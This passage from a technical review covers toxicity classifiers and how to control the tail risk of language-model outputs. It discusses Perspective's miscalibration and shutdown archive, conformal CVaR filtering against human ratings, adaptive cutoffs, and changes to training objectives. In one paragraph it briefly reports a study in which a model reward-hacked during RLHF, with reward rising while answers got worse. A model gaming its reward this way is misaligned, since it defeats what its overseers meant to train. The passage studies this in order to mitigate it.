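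Nogara and colleagues report that the gap between the German text's score and its translation's score grew with the German score (correlation 0.9). This is weak evidence that the bias is worst at the top. Most of the translations scored near zero, so the gap was close to the German score itself and would have risen with it anyway.

More than 10% of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries took one of a handful of values, repeated to eight decimal places. The researchers could not trace these values to particular words or characters. Recalibration cannot separate texts that share a score.

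Scores can also be too low in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Training a multilingual model on Perspective's scores would therefore require a separate audit for each language, and scores could be too high in one language and too low in another.

### After Perspective closes

More than 1,000 organisations have used Perspective, according to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will end after 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Until then, researchers who still have access can audit Perspective on a model's outputs.

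To preserve some of Perspective's behaviour, Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. They collected the scores, which cover toxicity and five other attributes, between 22 May and 28 August 2026. Each record has an identifier and the time of the query but not the text, which users have to fetch from the original dataset.

With the archive, researchers can study the top band of Perspective's last versions on a much larger scale than before. It covers almost two million records from Civil Comments, and the share of annotators who called each comment toxic is already public. If just one in 1,000 of these comments scored above 0.9, researchers would have nearly 2,000 rated texts, six times as many as the audit above requires. However, the results might make Perspective look better calibrated than it is, because the labels come from Jigsaw's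 own annotation scheme. Hartmann and colleagues point out that agreement with such labels shows only that the classifier reproduces the scheme.

The archive also includes RealToxicityPrompts, so researchers can compare the dataset's scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026 to see how the top band changed. They can also run a newer classifier on the same texts and find the cutoff that flags as many of them as Perspective's 0.9 does. This would help connect old studies with new ones, but it wouldn't show that the new cutoff matches human judgement.

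The archive has some permanent limitations. Perspective never gave its versions public numbers, so the time of a query is the only clue to which version produced the score. Some social media posts are no longer available, and if platforms removed the most abusive ones, the remaining texts will make the top band look less toxic than it was. No one can use the archive to score a new text, such as an output from a model in training or an old sentence with one word changed.

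Hartmann and colleagues therefore want researchers to use the archive only as a fixed reference for historical comparison. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with open weights. Detoxify has open weights, but researchers would first have to calibrate it on the texts they are evaluating.

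## Can tail risk be tied to human ratings instead of raw scores?

A developer can measure the tail with human ratings and use the classifier only as a filter, whereas recalibration corrects the classifier's scores but still relies on them to measure the tail. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) use human ratings this way in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*. Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a cutoff, and their guarantees don't depend on how the model or the classifier works.

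### Setting the cut

The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw prompts at random from the kind the model will face, and sample several responses to each.
2. Score every response with the classifier, and have people rate it from 0 to 1, for instance by the share of raters who call it toxic.
3. Choose a possible cut and keep only the responses that score below it.
4. For each prompt, take the worst human rating among the kept responses. If none remain, the model declines to answer, which counts as 0.
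5. Estimate the CVaR of these worst ratings across all prompts, and add a margin for sampling error. The result is an upper confidence bound.
6. Repeat with other cuts, from the tightest upwards, and choose the loosest one before the bound first exceeds the target.

Once deployed, the model generates responses to a new prompt until one scores below the cut. That response is no worse than the worst one kept, so the limit applies to it too.

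In this invented example, each cell gives the classifier's score and then the human rating.

| Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.0 | 0.40, 0.1 | 0.95, 0.2 |
| B | 0.20, 0.1 | 0.60, 0.5 | 0.80, 0.9 |
| C | 0.05, 0.0 | 0.30, 0.3 | 0.70, 0.4 |
| D | 0.15, 0.0 | 0.25, 0.1 | 0.92, 0.8 |
| E | 0.35, 0.2 | 0.55, 0.2 | 0.85, 0.6 |

Let the target be 0.3 and α = 0.4, so CVaR is the average for the worst two of the five prompts. The next table leaves out the confidence margin.

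| Cut | Worst kept rating for A, B, C, D, E | CVaR | Responses kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0, none, 0.0, 0.0, none | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.45 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.85 | 15 |

The loosest cutoff that meets the target is 0.5. If new responses resemble these, the model will have to generate an average of about 2.1 responses for each one it sends.

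With real data, the margin matters. For 95% confidence it is

1.645 × σ / (α√n),

where n is the number of prompts and σ is the standard deviation of the worst ratings, after raising those below the tail's threshold to the threshold. Suppose ratings are simply 0 or 1, α = 0.1, and 3% of prompts have a toxic response among those kept. The estimated CVaR is 0.3. The margin is about 0.16 with 300 prompts and 0.04 with 6,000.

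At 32 responses per prompt, three ratings each and half a minute per rating, raters need 240 hours for 300 prompts and 4,800 hours for 6,000. They can skip some of this work by starting with the lowest-scoring responses and stopping once the bound exceeds the target. If the cutoff ends up near 0.5, nobody has to read the top band, so the procedure can control tail risk without measuring how many of the highest-scored texts are false positives.

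### Why a bad score is safe but expensive

The guarantee doesn't require calibrated scores, because the CVaR estimate uses only human ratings. The classifier determines which responses stay, and people then rate how bad those are. Raising the cutoff can only add responses, so the worst rating for a prompt never falls.

Suppose the classifier had given B's worst response a score of 0.30 instead of 0.80. At a cut of 0.5, the worst rating for B would be 0.9 and CVaR would be 0.6. Only the cut of 0.2 would meet the target, and it would leave three of the 15 responses, with no answer to B or E. The classifier's mistake would make the filter stricter, but it wouldn't let a toxic response through unnoticed.

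Chen and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds however poorly the scores match human ratings. Unlike tail training, it doesn't assume that the scores rank texts correctly, give accurate probabilities or have meaningful distances between them. But it treats the human ratings as a measure of harm, and the share of people who object may not measure harm.

For the version that Chen and colleagues recommend, the stated confidence is exact only as the number of rated prompts grows without bound. The proof assumes that ratings vary continuously, although an average of three yes-or-no votes can take only four values. Two other versions are valid for any sample size, but they are more cautious and reject more responses. A developer should also stop sampling after as many attempts as the raters saw per prompt, and then decline, because otherwise the model may eventually answer prompts that counted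 as harmless refusals when the cut was set.

A poor classifier raises the cost because its cut removes many harmless responses along with the toxic ones. Kotte (2026) works out the minimum cost for a related problem in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*. If the average harm is μ and the target is t, any valid method must reject at least

(μ − t) / (1 − t)

of the outputs. The responses that remain can contribute at most t each to the average, and the rejected ones at most 1 each.

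Kotte's limit concerns average harm, but it also applies to CVaR when ratings are yes-or-no. With these ratings, a CVaR of 0.3 at α = 0.1 means that 3% of answers are toxic. If 5% of a model's responses are toxic, a perfect classifier could meet this target by rejecting about 2% of all responses. A weak classifier might have to reject 70% of the harmless responses to remove 82% of the toxic ones. The model would then generate 3.4 responses for each one it sends. If the score is uninformative, the only valid rule is to reject everything.

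False positives in the top band make this problem worse. In the example, the filter discards prompt A's third response because it has a score of 0.95, although its human rating is only 0.2. If a classifier scores text higher because it names a group, users who ask about that group will wait longer for an answer or get none.

### A test without human raters

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta, generated 40 responses to each prompt. The researchers removed responses that were low-quality or too similar to others, and kept at most 32 per prompt. They used 60% of the prompts to set the cut and the other 40% to test it, at α = 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 and with targets from 0.15 to 0.35.

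Detoxify's scores stood in for human ratings. For the machine scores, the researchers retrained Detoxify on deliberately skewed samples of comments to produce three other classifiers. The rank correlations between their scores and the original Detoxify's were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78.

The average CVaR on the test prompts stayed below the target in every setting. The recommended version came closest to the target and needed the fewest samples. Its advantage over the cautious versions grew as α shrank. The number of samples per answer fell as the correlation rose, which matches the theory.

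The test shows that the procedure works when one classifier stands in for people, but not that real readers would find the filtered responses less toxic. If Detoxify gives friendly swearing a high score, that score counts as correct in the experiment. The retrained classifiers also started from Detoxify, so they probably share many of its errors. Real raters might agree with a classifier much less, and the filter would then be less efficient than the experiment suggests.

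Using machine scores alongside human ratings might reduce the number of ratings needed. *QuEst* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) estimates CVaR from a small set of trusted labels and a large set of machine-generated ones. Suppose the CVaR of the machine scores is 0.60 on 2,000 responses. On 200 responses that people have also rated, the CVaR is 0.65 for the machine scores and 0.42 for the human ratings. The machine-score CVaR is 0.23 too high on the rated responses, so the corrected estimate is 0.60 − 0.23 = 0.37. The full method also adjusts how much weight the machine scores get, and in large samples it is at least as precise as using the trusted labels alone.

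In a toxicity test on eight chatbots, this gave smaller errors than using the trusted labels alone, and the errors shrank as the two sets of labels agreed more closely. But the trusted labels came from a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, so this experiment used no human judgements of toxicity either.

### When the prompts change

The guarantee holds only if new prompts come from the same distribution as the rated ones. A cutoff set using the openings of web sentences as prompts provides little assurance about responses to people trying to provoke abuse. In Kotte's experiments on tasks such as question answering, a fixed cutoff missed its target in 14 of 16 transfers from one dataset to another. These transfers were hard cases because the model's average error exceeded the target.

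The same team proposes a cut that adapts in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026). After each prompt, the program computes

ℓ = c + (1/α) max(R − c, 0),

where R is the worst human rating among the accepted responses and c is a running estimate of the tail's threshold. It then moves the cut by 0.05 × (target − ℓ). Suppose the target is 0.1, α = 0.15 and c = 0.05. A response rated 0.9 lowers the cut by 0.28, and a harmless one raises it by only 0.0025. One bad response therefore takes more than 100 harmless ones to offset.

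Over a long enough run, this keeps CVaR at or near the target, even if an adversary chooses the prompts. In tests with Llama 3.2-3B, CVaR stayed close to the target of 0.1 even as the sampled responses grew more toxic. A fixed cut based on the first 1,000 samples rejected much more than necessary, keeping CVaR far below the target.

The adaptive method needs a rating after every prompt, which would be hard to get from people on a busy service. In the experiment, Detoxify again supplied the "human" ratings. The guarantee covers the whole run rather than any particular day, so tail risk can exceed the target for a while.

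Both methods filter outputs and leave the language model unchanged. This avoids the side effects of training, but anyone who runs the model without the filter gets its original tail risk. Retraining the model changes its responses, so the developer would have to collect new ratings and set a new cutoff.

### From filtering to training

*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) builds this kind of CVaR control into a model's training and reports better performance than adding it afterwards. It mentions language-model alignment only as a future use. Chen and colleagues suggest, but leave for later work, replacing each raw score with the lowest target whose cut would let the response through. In the five-prompt example, a response that scores 0.6 needs the cut of 0.75, so its new score would be that cut's target, 0.45. This score would describe the human-rated risk of accepting everything up to that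 response, rather than the harm in the response itself.

Three simpler changes to the training objective would also bring it closer to human judgement: replacing each score with a measured toxic rate, capping the highest scores, and rating severity separately. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have used human ratings to test any of these changes in CVaR training on toxicity, but researchers have tried similar changes elsewhere.

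### Replacing scores with measured rates

Using the toxic rates from the audit example in the previous section, a training program would replace every score between 0.90 and 0.95 with 0.40, and scores in the two higher bands with 0.70 and 0.85, respectively. The objective would then no longer depend on the classifier's scores being accurate probabilities.

A table of bands can also correct the ranking between bands, which isotonic regression cannot do. In the earlier tail of eight false positives at 0.99 and twelve toxic texts at 0.93, the false positives had 67% of the weight in the CVaR gradient. If a larger audit found that 40% of all texts near 0.99 and 60% of those near 0.93 are toxic, and the tail's threshold became 0.30, the false positives' share would fall to 18%. The audit needs enough ratings to show that such a reversal isn't due to chance.

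The drawback is that every text in a band gets the same value, so training would penalize a friendly obscenity and a threat equally if both score 0.97. The rates also become outdated as training makes toxic outputs rarer.

*SCRIBE* (2026) uses a similar table to train language models to use software tools. A second model gives each step of a task a score from 0 to 3, and the table adjusts that score according to how often such steps led to success. The researchers checked 100 steps by hand and found no systematic disagreement with the scores. This supports the scores but doesn't show how much the table improved training. SCRIBE's table preserves the order of the scores, so it could not correct scores that rank steps in the wrong order.

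Using more information than the score can help separate texts within a band. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which maps a language model's ratings to trusted labels, also adjusts for the length of each response, because such models often favour long answers. This improved the ranking. The paper uses the corrected scores to evaluate models, not to train them. A toxicity version could use separate tables for texts with and without swear words, so that friendly profanity would no longer be assigned the toxic rate of other high-scoring texts. Each extra table would need its own rated sample from every band.

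### Capping the highest scores

A cap treats every score above a certain level as equal to that level. If an audit has enough ratings to support scores up to 0.95 but not beyond, the training program would use 0.95 for a text that scores 0.99. This relaxes the assumption about distances only above the cap.

In the same tail of 20 texts, with a threshold of 0.90, capping scores at 0.95 reduces the false positives' share of the weight from 67% to 53%, or from 80% to 56% if the reward uses logits.

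Capping removes any real differences in harm above the cap. It can also stop training. If the whole tail scores above the cap, every text in it has the same capped score, which is also the tail's threshold. The exact CVaR gradient is then zero, even if every text in the tail is a threat.

The most direct experiments with capping rewards concern helpfulness. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO. Without a limit, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse. A fixed ceiling reduced the problem, but limiting rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average did not. The model trained with that moving limit won almost none of its comparisons with the model from before reinforcement learning, possibly because the limit can rise along with the rewards.

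This evidence transfers poorly to toxicity. Fu and colleagues limit the reward for the best answers, whereas a cap on toxicity scores limits the penalty for the worst ones. They also consider low rewards relatively safe to optimise, which gives little reason to expect the same benefit from capping penalties. *LongR* (2026) does limit extreme penalties, but in training on long documents, which is a very different task, and the overall test score rose only from 36.23 to 36.98.

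It is also unclear how much the lost distinctions matter. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, argue that the rewards below a cap need careful design too. But the best design in their theory has only two levels, full reward above a threshold and none below it. For toxicity, this would mean that a model can learn from yes-or-no labels, without scores for how much worse one toxic text is than another. Their theory assumes that the true value of each response is known and maximises the average value, so it does not settle what works for the tail.

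### Rating severity separately

Toxicity scores combine how likely a text is to be toxic with how harmful it would be if it were, and raters could judge these separately. The mild insult and the veiled threat from the first section should score 0.95 and 0.60. If raters give the insult a severity of 0.1 and the threat 0.9, multiplying each score by its severity gives 0.095 for the insult and 0.54 for the threat, so the threat ranks higher.

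This is the only one of the three changes that directly addresses harm. It relaxes the assumption that distances between toxicity scores measure differences in harm. It still needs accurate probabilities, and it adds a second set of ratings on which raters will also disagree. Severe texts are rare, so a severity model would have few examples of the texts that matter most. The product is also an average, so it can understate the worst outcomes. A text with a one-in-ten chance of being a serious threat could get the same value as a text that is certainly a mild insult.

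*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains one model to classify responses as safe or unsafe and to rank them by severity. This model picked the safer of two responses more accurately than the other models tested, mostly because of the severity training. Many of the test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the advantage may be smaller on other data.

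How raters express severity also matters. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises cost models, which estimate the harm in a response, when they learn only from comparisons, because they must then rate one of two harmless responses as worse. The paper also gives examples of a cost model penalising certain terms regardless of context, much as toxicity classifiers do with swear words. A scale with a clear level for "harmless" would avoid the forced choice. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, uses a four-level scale that starts at "negligible" and combines severity with the likelihood of real-world harm. The safety training it tests made the remaining failures less severe, as graded by a reasoning model.

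Liu and colleagues have come closest to training on the tail of severity. In one experiment, they used CVaR training with a harmfulness cost from the Safe RLHF project, whose approach *Certifiable Safe RLHF* criticises. With the sign reversed so that higher is better, the average for the worst fifth of Pythia-70M's responses rose from −2.83 to 8.54. The same cost model provided the training signal and scored the responses. As in the toxicity experiment, Gemma 4 preferred the trained model in every comparison at that risk level, but no people rated the responses.
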